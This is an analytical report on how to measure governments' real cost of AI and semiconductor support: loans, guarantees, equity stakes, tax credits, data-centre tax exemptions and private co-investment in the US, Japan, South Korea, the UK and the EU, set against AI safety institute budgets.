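The government may not expect the loans to cost it anything. OpenOMB's *CHIPS Direct Loan Financing Account*, which reproduces the White House budget office's spending approvals, lists loans of $5 billion and $500 million. It also shows the account borrowing about $62 million and transferring $58.8 million of that "to receipt account". Agencies use receipt accounts to record the gain when they expect a loan to earn more than it costs, so the transfer is probably an expected profit of about 1%. OpenOMB also lists a third loan, of $1.3 billion, with a transfer of $79.5 million, or about 6%.

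If that reading is right, the official cost of the first two loans is slightly below zero. Their fair-value cost is probably positive. Across all federal credit, CBO's fair-value rate is 3.5 percentage points above the official one, and adding that gap would put the cost at roughly $130 million. The gap for semiconductor factories could well be larger. Even if the cost were five times that estimate, the $5.5 billion of loans would add less than $0.7 billion to the programme's public cost.

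### Japan's ¥10 trillion framework

In November 2024 the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, announced ¥10 trillion, then about $65 billion, for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. The Japan Times (2024) described it as a plan of "subsidies and other financial incentives". The 

 *AI and Semiconductor Industry Strengthening Framework* (2026) gives its horizon as seven years, an average of a little over ¥1.4 trillion a year.

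The budgets adopted or drafted so far show how much of this is cash. METI's *参考資料（AI・半導体産業基盤強化フレームにおける各予算事業について）* (2026), a set of slides from Japan's industry ministry, lists the budget lines inside the framework. Grouped by type of support, they come to:

| Budget | Subsidies, grants and contracts | State equity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 supplementary | ¥1,463.0bn | none | ¥1,463.0bn |
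| Fiscal 2025 initial | ¥232.8bn | ¥100.0bn | ¥332.8bn |
| Fiscal 2025 supplementary | ¥252.5bn | none | ¥252.5bn |
| Fiscal 2026 initial (draft) | ¥1,068.1bn | ¥150.0bn | ¥1,218.1bn |
| All four | ¥3,016.4bn | ¥250.0bn | ¥3,266.4bn |

Nearly a third of the ¥10 trillion in Japan's framework has a budget line, and about 92% of that third is money the government does not expect to get back as a lender or shareholder. The framework is therefore much closer to a real spending programme than its vague description suggests. Some of the money goes to chips with many uses besides AI, but whether to count that as AI spending is a separate question.

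Guarantees hardly appear in these budgets. The closest item is ¥980 million for studies, which include expert checks before the government gives financial support to a chipmaker. Yet guarantees are central to the plan for Rapidus, the company Japan is backing to make the most advanced chips. METI (2026) hopes state guarantees will help Rapidus borrow at least ¥2 trillion from private lenders. Japan's three largest banks have submitted a letter of intent for loans of up to ¥2 trillion, according to Adnkronos' *3 Japan Megabanks Eye Loans of Up to 2 T. Yen*.

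The cost of guaranteeing ¥2 trillion depends on how likely Rapidus is to fail. Assuming a 60% loss on default, the expected cost is ¥60 billion if the chance of default is 5%, and ¥240 billion if it is 20%. The higher figure seems more realistic for a company that has yet to begin mass production. Its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, told reporters early in 2026 that management still considered itself at the first station of the climb, a reference to the ten stations on Japanese mountain trails. If the ¥10 trillion framework counts the guarantee at face value, counting it at ¥240 billion instead would lower the total by about ¥1.8 trillion.

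Reports on Rapidus also mix different kinds of support. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) puts cumulative state support at up to ¥2.454 trillion. METI's plan shows about ¥1.7 trillion of research contracts up to fiscal 2025, and the new ¥631.5 billion brings that to about ¥2.33 trillion. Most of the difference is probably the ¥100 billion the government had already paid for shares. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Rapidus Secures Additional ¥150 Billion to Advance 2nm Semiconductor Production* (2026) reports that the government completed a further share purchase of ¥150 billion in June.

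### South Korea's National Growth Fund

South Korea's programme has a much larger headline total but contains much less cash. The Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025) describes a fund of ₩150 trillion, roughly $100 billion, over five years. Half is to come from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors. The fund plans to put ₩15 trillion directly into companies' shares and ₩35 trillion into shares through other funds. It has assigned ₩50 trillion each to infrastructure and cheap loans.

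The South Korean government plans to invest ₩30 trillion across several industries in 2026, of which ₩6 trillion is for AI and ₩4.2 trillion for semiconductors, according to The Asia Business Daily (2026).

The interest rate on the loans is about 2%, as the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025) explains. If the fund lent the whole ₩50 trillion for ten years at exactly 2%, with repayment at the end, the gift would depend on what the borrowers would otherwise have paid:

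| Market rate | Grant equivalent | Share of face value |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | ₩4.3tn | 9% |
| 4% | ₩8.1tn | 16% |
| 5% | ₩11.6tn | 23% |

The estimated cost of the 2026 loans depends on the accounting method. The Asia Business Daily's *2026 Management Plan Announced* reports that the loans carry rates close to those on government bonds. Under the American method, the only cost of a loan at the government's own borrowing rate is its expected defaults. At fair value, the same loan includes a substantial subsidy, because no private lender would offer such terms to a chip start-up.

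The only direct budget contribution the commission names is ₩1 trillion for 2026, one-thirtieth of that year's planned investment. This money absorbs losses before other investors' money does. If a pool of ₩10 trillion included the ₩1 trillion and lost 8% of its value, the government would lose ₩0.8 trillion and the other investors nothing. First-loss money therefore has a much higher expected cost than an ordinary investment of the same size, and in a risky portfolio it can cost nearly as much as a grant.

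However, the ₩1 trillion underestimates the full public cost, because the state-owned Korea Development Bank is to contribute enough to cover the interest on the bonds, and the government must repay the bondholders if the fund cannot. The ₩150 trillion is far too high, since half of it is private money and most of the rest should come back. A reasonable estimate would add the subsidy in the loans, the expected losses on the shares and infrastructure, and the bank's contribution. It would not also count the bonds that finance the loans and investments.

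A single deal can combine several of these elements. Digital Today reports that the fund will provide ₩500 billion for two AI data centres planned by Smilegate, a games company. Half is equity and half is subordinated loans, which Smilegate has to repay only after its other debts. A private lender would demand a high interest rate for being repaid last, so the subsidy per won lent is probably larger than in an ordinary loan.

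### Shares the state can sell

When a government buys shares at their market price, it exchanges cash for an asset of equal value, so the company receives no subsidy. If the government pays more than the market price, the subsidy is the excess, measured on the day of the deal. Later gains and losses matter to taxpayers, but they are investment results and do not change how much support the government chose to give.

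The cost of an equity stake in a young company is hard to estimate because the company often has no market price. The UK's Sovereign AI Fund is a £500 million venture fund, and its first equity investment was in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, according to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026). Suppose the fund puts £500 million into start-ups and sells its shares after ten years, and private investors would require a return of 12% a year for the same risk. The government would have to expect about £1.55 billion back for the investment to include no subsidy. If it expected to recover only its £500 million, those proceeds would be worth £161 million today, and the cost would be £339 million.

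Not all of the £500 million buys shares. The fund also offers companies "compute and other support" (UK government, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*). Computing time given to a start-up leaves the government with no asset to sell, so it should be counted as a grant. DSIT's £49.8 million for equity, loans and guarantees in 2026–27 is a better starting point for estimating that year's investments than a quarter of the headline total.

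The opposite happened with Intel, where the US government turned grant money into an investment. Quartz (2026) reports that in August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 each. Of the $8.9 billion price, $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act money that Intel had yet to receive, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Fortune (2025) reported that the government had already paid Intel another $2.2 billion in CHIPS grants.

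Intel's shares were trading above the $20.47 that the government paid, which gave it an immediate paper gain of about $1.9 billion on its $8.9 billion investment. Counting only the earlier $2.2 billion as a grant still slightly understates what the government gave away, because Intel's share price already reflected the grants that investors expected, and Commerce gave up the milestones that Intel would otherwise have had to meet.

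By April 2026 the stake was worth about $36 billion, a paper gain of almost $27 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). Those figures hold only if the government receives every share. Calcalist reports that it directly owned just over 270 million, with others held in escrow. At the same price, the shares it owned outright were worth about $22 billion. The Next Web's *US government’s Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* notes that the administration has set out no plan for selling.

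A comparison with safety funding should list the Intel stake separately, at the price the government paid, with its current value in a note. It should not subtract the $27 billion from the $30.9 billion in CHIPS grants, which would make the programme appear to have cost about $4 billion. The other companies still received their grants, and the apparent cost would rise again if Intel's share price fell, even with no change in policy.

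Shares can also bring control, which has no obvious price. The American government cannot vote its Intel shares and has no board seat, but Japan's first ¥100 billion investment in Rapidus bought 11.5% of the votes. The Japanese government also holds a "golden share" that lets it veto important decisions. If Rapidus ran into serious trouble, the government could convert its non-voting shares and hold more than two-thirds of the votes.

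### The same argument in climate finance

Rich countries have argued for many years about how to count loans. In 2009 they promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries deal with climate change. The OECD, which tracks the promise, counts loans at face value, and much of the public money has been loans. Oxfam counts only the grant equivalent and arrives at a far smaller total. Its central objection, that a loan repaid with interest is not the same sort of help as a grant, applies equally to AI programmes.

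Defenders of the official totals reply that face value measures the finance made available. A country that wants to build a solar plant needs the full construction cost at the start, and a loan can provide it even if the subsidy in the loan is small. The same is true of a chip factory. Without a state guarantee, Rapidus might be unable to borrow ¥2 trillion at any interest rate, and the expected loss of ¥240 billion is a poor measure of how much the guarantee would allow it to build.

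Face value is a reasonable measure of the investment a programme supports, but grant equivalent is the right measure of its cost to the public and the figure to compare with a safety institute's budget. An institute cannot use loans to hire a larger team because it earns no revenue to repay them.

Aid statistics show that governments can agree on a stricter measure of loans, one that counts only the part that amounts to a gift (the grant equivalent). The OECD's headline measure of official aid has done this for loans to governments since the 2018 figures, using discount rates of 6% to 9% depending on how poor the borrowing country is. Critics say these rates are too high and so overstate the gift. Under the Paris Agreement, rich countries report the face value of their climate loans and may add the grant equivalent. AI industrial programmes have no common rule for reporting either figure,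 so anyone comparing them has to reconstruct the terms of each loan, guarantee and share purchase.

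## Tax credits that appear in no appropriation

A government can support an industry by taxing it less, without spending anything. Economists call the lost revenue a tax expenditure. It rarely appears in the total a minister announces.

An investment tax credit lowers a company's tax bill by a percentage of what the company spends on qualifying buildings and equipment. If a chipmaker spends $10 billion on a factory and all of it qualifies, a 35% credit is worth $3.5 billion. The company works out the amount and claims it on its tax return. The legislature votes once, when it creates the credit. Many credits have no ceiling, so if companies double their qualifying spending, the government gives up twice as much revenue without another vote.

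### Measuring revenue that never arrives

A finance ministry can add up the grants it has paid, but it has to estimate a tax expenditure by comparing the tax companies owe with what they would owe under a "normal" tax system. Since 1974, US law has required the federal budget to include a list of these estimates. govinfo's *Tax Expenditure Estimates*, a chapter of the 2027 budget, describes tax expenditures as alternatives to direct spending.

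Repealing a tax credit would not necessarily bring in the estimated revenue, because companies would change their plans. The US Treasury also does not publish a total for these estimates, because changing one provision alters the cost of others.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* can also mislead anyone who reads only its main table, which covers lost revenue. Some credits are worth more than the tax a company owes, and the government pays the difference in cash, which the Treasury records in a separate table. For the credit on chip factories, the Treasury expects $23.1 billion of lost revenue and $17.7 billion of cash payments from 2026 to 2035. The main table therefore leaves out 43% of the full $40.8 billion cost.

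Tax deferrals need different treatment because, as with loans, present value is a better measure of the subsidy than cash cost. American companies can deduct the cost of domestic research immediately instead of spreading it over several years, so they pay less tax now and more later. The Treasury puts the cash cost at $21.7 billion for fiscal 2025, but the present value of the revenue lost on research carried out in calendar 2025 is only $4.4 billion.

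### The American credit for chip factories

The largest tax credit in this field is the advanced manufacturing investment credit (section 48D of the US tax code). The CHIPS Act of 2022 created it at a rate of 25% for factories that make semiconductors or chipmaking equipment. The Congressional Budget Office (2022) noted that the same bill authorised about $200 billion, mainly for research. Congress still had to appropriate that money, but the credit needed no further vote.

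A company earns the credit in the year it puts a building or machine into service, under Treasury rules reproduced by Justia (2024). It can take the credit in cash even if it owes no tax, as Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* explains, so for a company with little taxable profit the credit works much like a grant.

In July 2025 Congress raised the credit's rate to 35% for property placed in service after 2025. This increased the expected credit on memory-chip maker Micron's first two factories in New York State from $11.3 billion to about $16 billion, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Trump’s Big Bill Boosts Micron’s Tax Break for Chip Plants*. The factories will cost about $48 billion, and the credit is by far their largest subsidy.

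Congress did not change the construction deadline, so companies must still start building by 31 December 2026. When the Senate was considering a 30% rate, Bloomberg Tax argued that a higher rate without a later deadline would mostly help projects already under way. That is a serious criticism of the policy, but it does not affect the accounting, because the government gives up the same revenue whether or not the credit changed a company's plans.

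Congress had not extended the deadline by late November 2026. On 19 November, Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would add five years, as 박 (2026) reports in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*. The leaders of the Senate Finance Committee had called for an extension in August, according to Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) urges Congress to let the credit expire.

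### Why the cost estimates moved

In July 2022 CBO expected the credit to cost $24.3 billion through 2031, $22.1 billion of it by 2026, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion*. At a 25% rate, $24.3 billion corresponds to a little under $100 billion of qualifying investment. Micron's two New York factories alone account for about half that much.

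Companies then announced far more construction than CBO had assumed. In June 2024 the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research centre, used investment trends to estimate that the credit could cost more than $85 billion, according to Accounting Today's *U.S. extends 25% chip tax credit*. At a 25% rate, that implies about $340 billion of qualifying investment.

The Treasury's forecast a few months later was much closer to CBO's. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Tax Expenditures FY2026* (2024) puts the cost at $24.7 billion for 2025–2034. The Treasury's next forecast, made after Congress raised the rate, comes to $41.4 billion for the same ten years. The figures below combine lost revenue and cash payments:

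| Fiscal year | Forecast of November 2024 (25% rate) | Forecast of December 2025 (35% rate from 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.8bn | $0.6bn |
| 2026 | $4.2bn | $4.1bn |
| 2027 | $2.9bn | $9.5bn |
| 2028 | $2.9bn | $11.0bn |
| 2029 | $2.7bn | $10.6bn |
| 2030 | $2.8bn | $6.4bn |
| 2031–2034 | $5.4bn | −$0.7bn |
| Total | $24.7bn | $41.4bn |

The higher rate explains only part of the increase. Raising the rate from 25% to 35% makes the credit 40% larger, which alone would have raised the total to about $35 billion. The rest probably reflects higher expected investment.

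The cost also arrives later than CBO expected. A chip factory takes years to build, and the company receives nothing from the credit until the equipment enters service. The deadline applies to the start of construction, so a factory begun in December 2026 can still produce claims in 2029 or 2030. Once Congress had raised the rate, companies also had a reason to wait, because $10 billion of equipment would earn an extra $1 billion in credit by entering service in January 2026 instead of December 2025.

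The small negative figure for 2031–2034 probably arises because a company has to subtract the credit from the costs it can deduct from its profits, which raises its tax bills in later years.

The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, put the cost of raising the credit from 25% to 35% at $14.9 billion over 2025–2034. At that cost per percentage point, the full 35% credit on the same property should cost about $52 billion, a quarter more than the Treasury's total. A 35% credit on the Peterson Institute's investment figures would cost nearly $120 billion if all the property entered service after 2025.

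The Treasury's latest forecast is probably the best central estimate, because the department can see what companies have claimed. It is still uncertain, since it rose by two-thirds in a year.

### Hidden support and money nobody claims

A comparison that counts only CHIPS grants to American chipmakers, and not the tax credit, misses more than half of the combined total. Commerce had awarded $31.2 billion in grants by April 2026, and the Treasury expects the credit to cost $40.8 billion in 2026–2035. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that wants the credit extended, complained that most people focused on the $39 billion for grants and loans even though the credit was more important.

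Counting the credit at a forecast value can overstate industrial support. The Treasury's 2024 forecast for fiscal 2025 was about $3.2 billion higher than its later estimate for that year. That difference is more than 300 times the US safety institute's $10 million budget for 2024/25.

Corporate announcements are an even worse basis for the calculation. 박 reports that companies have announced more than $825 billion of American semiconductor investment since the CHIPS Act. Applying 35% to that sum gives $289 billion, about seven times the Treasury's forecast. But some of these factories will miss the construction deadline or never be built, and spending on land does not qualify.

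An analyst should therefore list the credit separately, using the latest estimate for the year being compared. Dividing the ten-year total by ten gives $4.1 billion a year, which is about right for 2026 but far too low for 2028, when the Treasury expects the credit to cost $11 billion.

It is harder to say how much of this supports AI. The credit goes to factories that also make chips for cars, phones and weapons, although Michel calls it a data-centre subsidy. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend the credit to companies building AI data centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025). That would link the credit directly to AI, and a $10 billion data centre could then earn up to $3.5 billion. In August 2026 the credit still covered only makers of chips and chipmaking equipment.

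Other countries use tax relief too. According to Leddy, the trade association SEMI has told Congress that Japan offers chipmakers a 20% reduction in corporate income tax and that South Korea has research credits. Japan's total support is therefore probably larger than the subsidies and share purchases in its ¥10 trillion framework.

### State tax exemptions for data centres

According to News From The States, 38 American states offer tax incentives specifically for data centres, generally including sales tax exemptions on equipment. A company exempt from a 6% sales tax saves $600 million when it buys $10 billion of servers, and it saves again each time it replaces them.

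The cost has grown much faster than states expected. Most of the figures below come from Bloomberg Government. The latest Georgia figure comes from AutoInformed's account of a 2026 report by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies and wants to end these exemptions.

| State | Early figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | about $100m a year (forecast) | $1.6bn in fiscal 2025 |
| Texas | $130m (forecast) | over $1bn in fiscal 2025 |
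| Georgia | $10m in 2020 | $2.5bn in fiscal 2026 (forecast) |
| Illinois | $10m in the first year | $370m by the fourth year |

Virginia, Texas and Georgia together give up about $5.1 billion a year in tax revenue. That is more than the federal chip credit is projected to cost in fiscal 2026, although the state figures come from different years. Georgia's local governments also expect to lose $1.1 billion in 2026, so an analyst has to check whether the state's forecast already includes their losses before adding the two figures.

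A national total would be higher, but it cannot be calculated from published figures because at least 14 states do not disclose what their data-centre tax breaks cost. Fortune (2026) reports that Illinois stopped publishing its yearly revenue loss in fiscal 2023, and that the number of exempt projects there grew from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, an earlier Good Jobs First report (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), attributes errors in states' cost estimates to the industry's rapid growth.

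Supporters deny that the exemptions are subsidies. The National Taxpayers Union argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, so exempting servers is ordinary treatment. Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* argues that a sales tax should fall on the final customer, and that taxing a company's equipment as well means taxing the same product more than once.

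Whether a sales tax exemption for data centres counts as a subsidy depends on the state's normal tax system. It is a subsidy if an ordinary company pays sales tax on its servers and a large data centre does not, but not if the state exempts all business machinery. Most states that have created a special exemption for data centres probably do tax ordinary companies' servers, since a general exemption would have made the special one unnecessary.

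A subsidy to data centres is only partly support for AI, because data centres also run websites, store files and stream video. The state figures do not separate these uses. If AI accounted for between a third and two-thirds of the equipment, the AI share of the $5.1 billion would be $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Those shares are assumptions, and an analyst who uses them should say so. A comparison of all American public support should include the state money, along with any safety work that states fund, but a comparison of federal programmes with a federal institute should leave it out.

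Future costs may be lower than recent trends suggest. In the summer of 2026 the governors of Ohio, Illinois and Massachusetts paused incentives for new projects, and Nebraska's governor ended access to one of the state's programmes, according to Thomson Reuters. But companies that already have an exemption may keep it for years.

### Tax relief for safety research

The US Treasury's list of tax expenditures has 175 entries, and none is specifically for AI safety. But AI companies can claim the general research credit for safety research that meets the usual conditions. That credit cost $36.1 billion across all industries in fiscal 2025.

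Under the simplified version of the credit, a company receives 14% of the amount by which its research spending exceeds half its annual average for the previous three years. A company that spends a steady $1 billion a year on research would receive 14% of $500 million, or $70 million. The rate is the same for safety research as for research that makes AI systems more powerful, so if the company spent $100 million of its budget on safety, about $7 million of the credit would relate to that work and $63 million to everything else.

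A public AI safety institute pays no corporate income tax and cannot claim the credit. It depends on government funding, so counting tax relief usually widens the gap between government support for industry and the institute's budget.

Non-profit safety groups benefit from the tax system because their donors can deduct gifts. At a tax rate of 35%, a donor who deducts $1 million saves $350,000, which is public support for safety work outside government. An analyst who counts this support should widen the safety side of the comparison to cover the non-profits, rather than add it to an institute's budget.

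## Private money counted in public totals

The totals for many AI programmes include co-investment, which is money the government expects companies and investors to put in alongside its own. Unlike grants, loans and tax credits, co-investment costs the taxpayer nothing, and it is often the largest part of the total.

When ministers promise to "mobilise" €30 billion, they are predicting that public money will help bring about €30 billion of investment. "Unlock" and "crowd in" usually refer only to the private part of that investment. Readers can't tell from any of these words how much the government itself will spend.

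### Two leverage ratios

A leverage ratio compares the investment in a programme with the public money that is supposed to have attracted it. One common form divides private investment (P) by public money (G), giving P/G. Another divides total investment by public money, giving (P + G)/G, which is always larger by one.

The EU's gigafactory tender combines €10 billion of public money with a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors. The €30 billion total is three times the public money, so an analyst has to divide it by 3 to find the public share. Dividing by 2, the ratio of private to public money, gives €15 billion, which is 50% too high.

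The regulation that governs the EU budget defines the "multiplier effect" as the investment made by recipients divided by the EU's contribution (European Court of Auditors, *The European Fund for Strategic Investments*, 2025). Money from national governments therefore counts as part of the result, not the cost. The EU budget is to supply half of the €10 billion for gigafactories, so the programme has a multiplier of 6 by this definition.

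### The €200 billion for InvestAI

Three-quarters of the €200 billion that Ursula von der Leyen announced in February 2025 was private money. According to Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025), she said the EU would contribute €50 billion and that "providers, investors and industry" had pledged the rest.

The €150 billion came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than 60 European companies including Airbus, Volkswagen and the AI developer Mistral. The group said that international investors had "earmarked" the money for AI opportunities in Europe over five years, an average of €30 billion a year. Earmarking is a statement of intent, and investors can still put the money elsewhere.

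The companies announced their €150 billion in pledges the day before von der Leyen launched InvestAI, and she described the EU's €50 billion as a "top up". That makes it hard to say that the EU's money mobilised the pledges. Investors may have pledged more because they knew public support was coming, but the order of events is not evidence of that.

Even the €50 billion is not clearly public spending. It includes a €20 billion fund for gigafactories. The European Commission said its first contributions would come from the existing programmes Digital Europe, Horizon Europe (research) and InvestEU. Member states could add money from their regional aid. The Commission gave no breakdown of the other €30 billion.

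The description of the gigafactory fund has also become less precise. On its project page, the European Commission now writes that €20 billion "will be mobilised", and that the scheme combines private investment with finance from the EU, its public bank (the European Investment Bank, or EIB) and national budgets. On that reading, the €20 billion already includes private money. The use of the name InvestAI has shifted too. The Commission used it for the whole €200 billion, but Protothema's *European Commission* (2025) applies it to the €50 billion alone.

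The Commission said that €10 billion of EU and national support for its existing AI factories, which are public computing centres, would bring in more than ten times as much private investment, or over €100 billion. It did not explain the calculation. Eighteen months later, it expected only €2 of private money for each public euro spent on gigafactories, which are larger and more commercial. Both ratios could be right if the first covers investment in all the AI businesses that might use the computers and the second covers only construction.

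France's €109 billion for AI infrastructure also needs to be broken down by payer. Without that breakdown, an analyst has no basis for counting any of it as French public spending.

### How the gigafactory tender is funded

The EU runs the tender through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. It plans up to seven gigafactories, each built in two phases. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives the most that each project can receive from the EU:

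| | Lot 1 (up to four projects) | Lot 2 (up to three larger projects) | All seven projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one, per project | €100m | €200m | €1bn in total |
| Phase two, per project | €400m | €800m | €4bn in total |
| Both phases, per project | €500m | €1,000m | €5bn in total |

Member states have to match the EU's money, which brings the public total to €10 billion.

Only the first phase has secure EU funding. Its €1 billion comes from the EU's current long-term budget, which ends in 2027. The €4 billion depends on the next budget, which governments have yet to agree on, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) by Open Future, a European digital-policy group. If member states matched the first €1 billion in full, secure public funding would total €2 billion, or about 7% of the €30 billion.

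The expected private investment follows largely from the tender's rules. The EU will pay for at most 17% of a gigafactory's computing equipment. If member states pay another 17%, companies have to pay the remaining 66%. At that ratio, €10 billion of public money corresponds to about €29.4 billion of equipment, of which companies pay €19.4 billion. That is close to the €20 billion the Commission hopes to attract, and buildings and power connections would add to the companies' costs.

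The private-to-public ratio of 2 is therefore mostly a condition of the tender, and is weak evidence of how strongly investors will respond. If companies build only two gigafactories, the ratio for those two will still be about 2, although the total will be far below €30 billion.

### Buying computing time

Public bodies will commit in advance to buying computing time, but the companies have to finance the building and chips themselves. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public sector as an "anchor customer", a large, reliable buyer whose contract helps a company raise money from others.

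Before the tender opened, EuroHPC JU said the public buyers would spread their payments over about five years, the normal working life of the equipment, and receive a share of the computing capacity in return. The payments would total somewhat more than an equivalent construction grant, to compensate the companies for waiting. A company could ask for money earlier if it provided a bank guarantee.

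This makes the yearly cost much smaller than the headline suggests, and delays it. Leaving aside the compensation for waiting, €2 billion of first-phase purchases over five years comes to €400 million a year, half of it from the EU budget. EuroHPC JU originally expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to open within 18 months. Unless companies take early payment, public bodies would pay little or nothing before 2028, so a comparison of 2026 spending should include almost none of the €10 billion.

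The public sector gets computing time in return for the €10 billion, so only part of the sum is subsidy. If it pays the market price, the subsidy is only the value of the guaranteed demand. If it pays more, the subsidy also includes the excess. The full purchase cost still belongs in a comparison of government spending on AI, since an institute's budget also buys services.

### Deadlines and bids

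Companies expressed strong interest before they had to commit any money. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 proposals for sites in 16 member states, according to its *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the companies were ready to invest more than €230 billion. Newswav's *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says* reports that she also said not all the proposals would materialise.

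On 22 October 2026, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no formal bids and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit complicated bids just before the deadline. But it does show that the €230 billion figure is a poor guide to how much private money is firmly committed.

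On 5 November EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline again, to 4 February 2027, but only for the four smaller projects. The deadline for the larger projects stayed at 3 December 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Part of the delay therefore came from the public funding in the total, which newspapers had been reporting since July as an offer of €10 billion.

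Companies were still forming groups to bid in mid-November. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports a joint bid by Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton.

### When the private side is partly public

Some of the €20 billion of "private" investment may come from governments. The tender allows public bodies to join the groups that build the gigafactories, and Spain's group includes the national and Catalan governments, according to Europa Press's *España presentará a partir de septiembre su candidatura* (2026).

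TIC's en la Web's *719 millones para la gigafactoría* (2026), a blog post that draws on a report in El País, lists the bidding company's shareholders. The Spanish state owns 47.99% and Catalonia 1%. Telefónica, Banco Santander and the construction group ACS own 15.67% each, and the AI company Multiverse Computing owns 4%. In June 2026 the Spanish cabinet approved €719 million for the project.

Suppose a company with those owners builds a €6 billion gigafactory. The EU and the member state each promise to buy €1 billion of computing time, and an official summary describes the other €4 billion as private. If the owners supply that €4 billion in proportion to their shares, the public owners provide about €1.96 billion. Public money then totals €3.96 billion and private money €2.04 billion, so the private-to-public ratio is about 0.5 instead of 2. The public share would be lower if the company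 borrowed some of the money from commercial banks, and higher if it borrowed from the EIB.

Spain also shows how uncertain the national contributions are. By October 2026 Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million to the first phase of their joint project, but Spain had secured only €50 million for the second, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). One of the larger projects could receive the maximum €800 million of EU money in phase two only if member states provided at least as much, which is sixteen times what Spain had secured. These sums may also overlap with the €719 million, so an analyst would need to check before adding them together.

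### What auditors found in the Juncker plan

The EU has used this approach before. In 2015 it launched the European Fund for Strategic Investments, often called the Juncker plan. After an extension in 2017, the fund had a €26 billion guarantee from the EU budget and €7.5 billion from the EIB, and aimed to mobilise €500 billion.

Under the plan, the €33.5 billion would let the EIB and its subsidiary, the European Investment Fund, provide about €100 billion of finance, three times as much. That finance would then support projects worth five times that amount, for a combined official multiplier of 15.

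By the end of 2022 the EIB reported that the fund had mobilised €503 billion, slightly more than the goal. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, concluded in 2025 that this was €131 billion too high:

| Reason | Effect on the reported total |
|---|---|
| The finance had not yet reached the companies | €77.4bn too high |
| Other EU programmes had supported the investment | €46.1bn too high |
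| The EIB had not fully allowed for cancelled finance | €7.4bn too high |
| The EIB had not updated figures for completed projects | €2.2bn too low |
| Some figures were three months out of date | €2.0bn too high |

The largest error came from counting €7.8 billion of finance that banks and investment funds had received or been promised but had not yet passed on. The EIB multiplied this by about ten and reported €77.4 billion of investment. In budget documents, the Commission described the whole €503 billion as "investments made by final recipients", although some recipients had yet to receive or invest anything.

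The second error concerned loans to small businesses. The EIB credited the fund with all the investment backed by €5.3 billion of guarantees, but under its agreement with the Commission only €3.4 billion of those guarantees belonged to the fund. The auditors therefore counted only 64% of the investment, reducing it from €127.7 billion to €81.6 billion.

The corrections reduce the investment the fund had mobilised to about €372 billion, and its multiplier from the reported 16 to roughly 12. The auditors still concluded that the fund had contributed substantially to closing Europe's investment gap. The gigafactory tender has a much lower ratio, but all of its €20 billion is currently future investment, the type that caused the largest error.

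The auditors had raised similar doubts in 2019. The Commission had claimed €335 billion by mid-2018, but the auditors said signed agreements could mobilise at most €236 billion, according to the news report *EU investment plans results may be overstated auditors say*. According to Science|Business' *Auditors say Commission and EIB exaggerated benefits of the Juncker Plan*, the Commission replied that the auditors lacked "the full picture", and the head of the EIB disputed their method.

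InvestEU, the successor to the Juncker plan and one of the first sources of money for InvestAI, has prompted the same dispute. The Commission credits it with mobilising nearly €300 billion in four years. *How InvestEU Undermines The Just Transition*, by Counter Balance, a group that campaigns on public finance, objects that the figure is based on estimates and that only a fraction of the investment has taken place.

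### What would have been invested anyway

The corrected €372 billion still does not measure the fund's effect, because companies would have made some of the investments without it. For private money, a programme's additionality is what companies invest with the programme minus what they would have invested without it.

The auditors give an example of two €15,000 projects guaranteed by the fund. The first would not have happened without the guarantee, so the additional investment is €15,000. The company would have carried out the second anyway on a smaller scale, for €10,000, so the additional investment is only €5,000. The official method records €15,000 for each.

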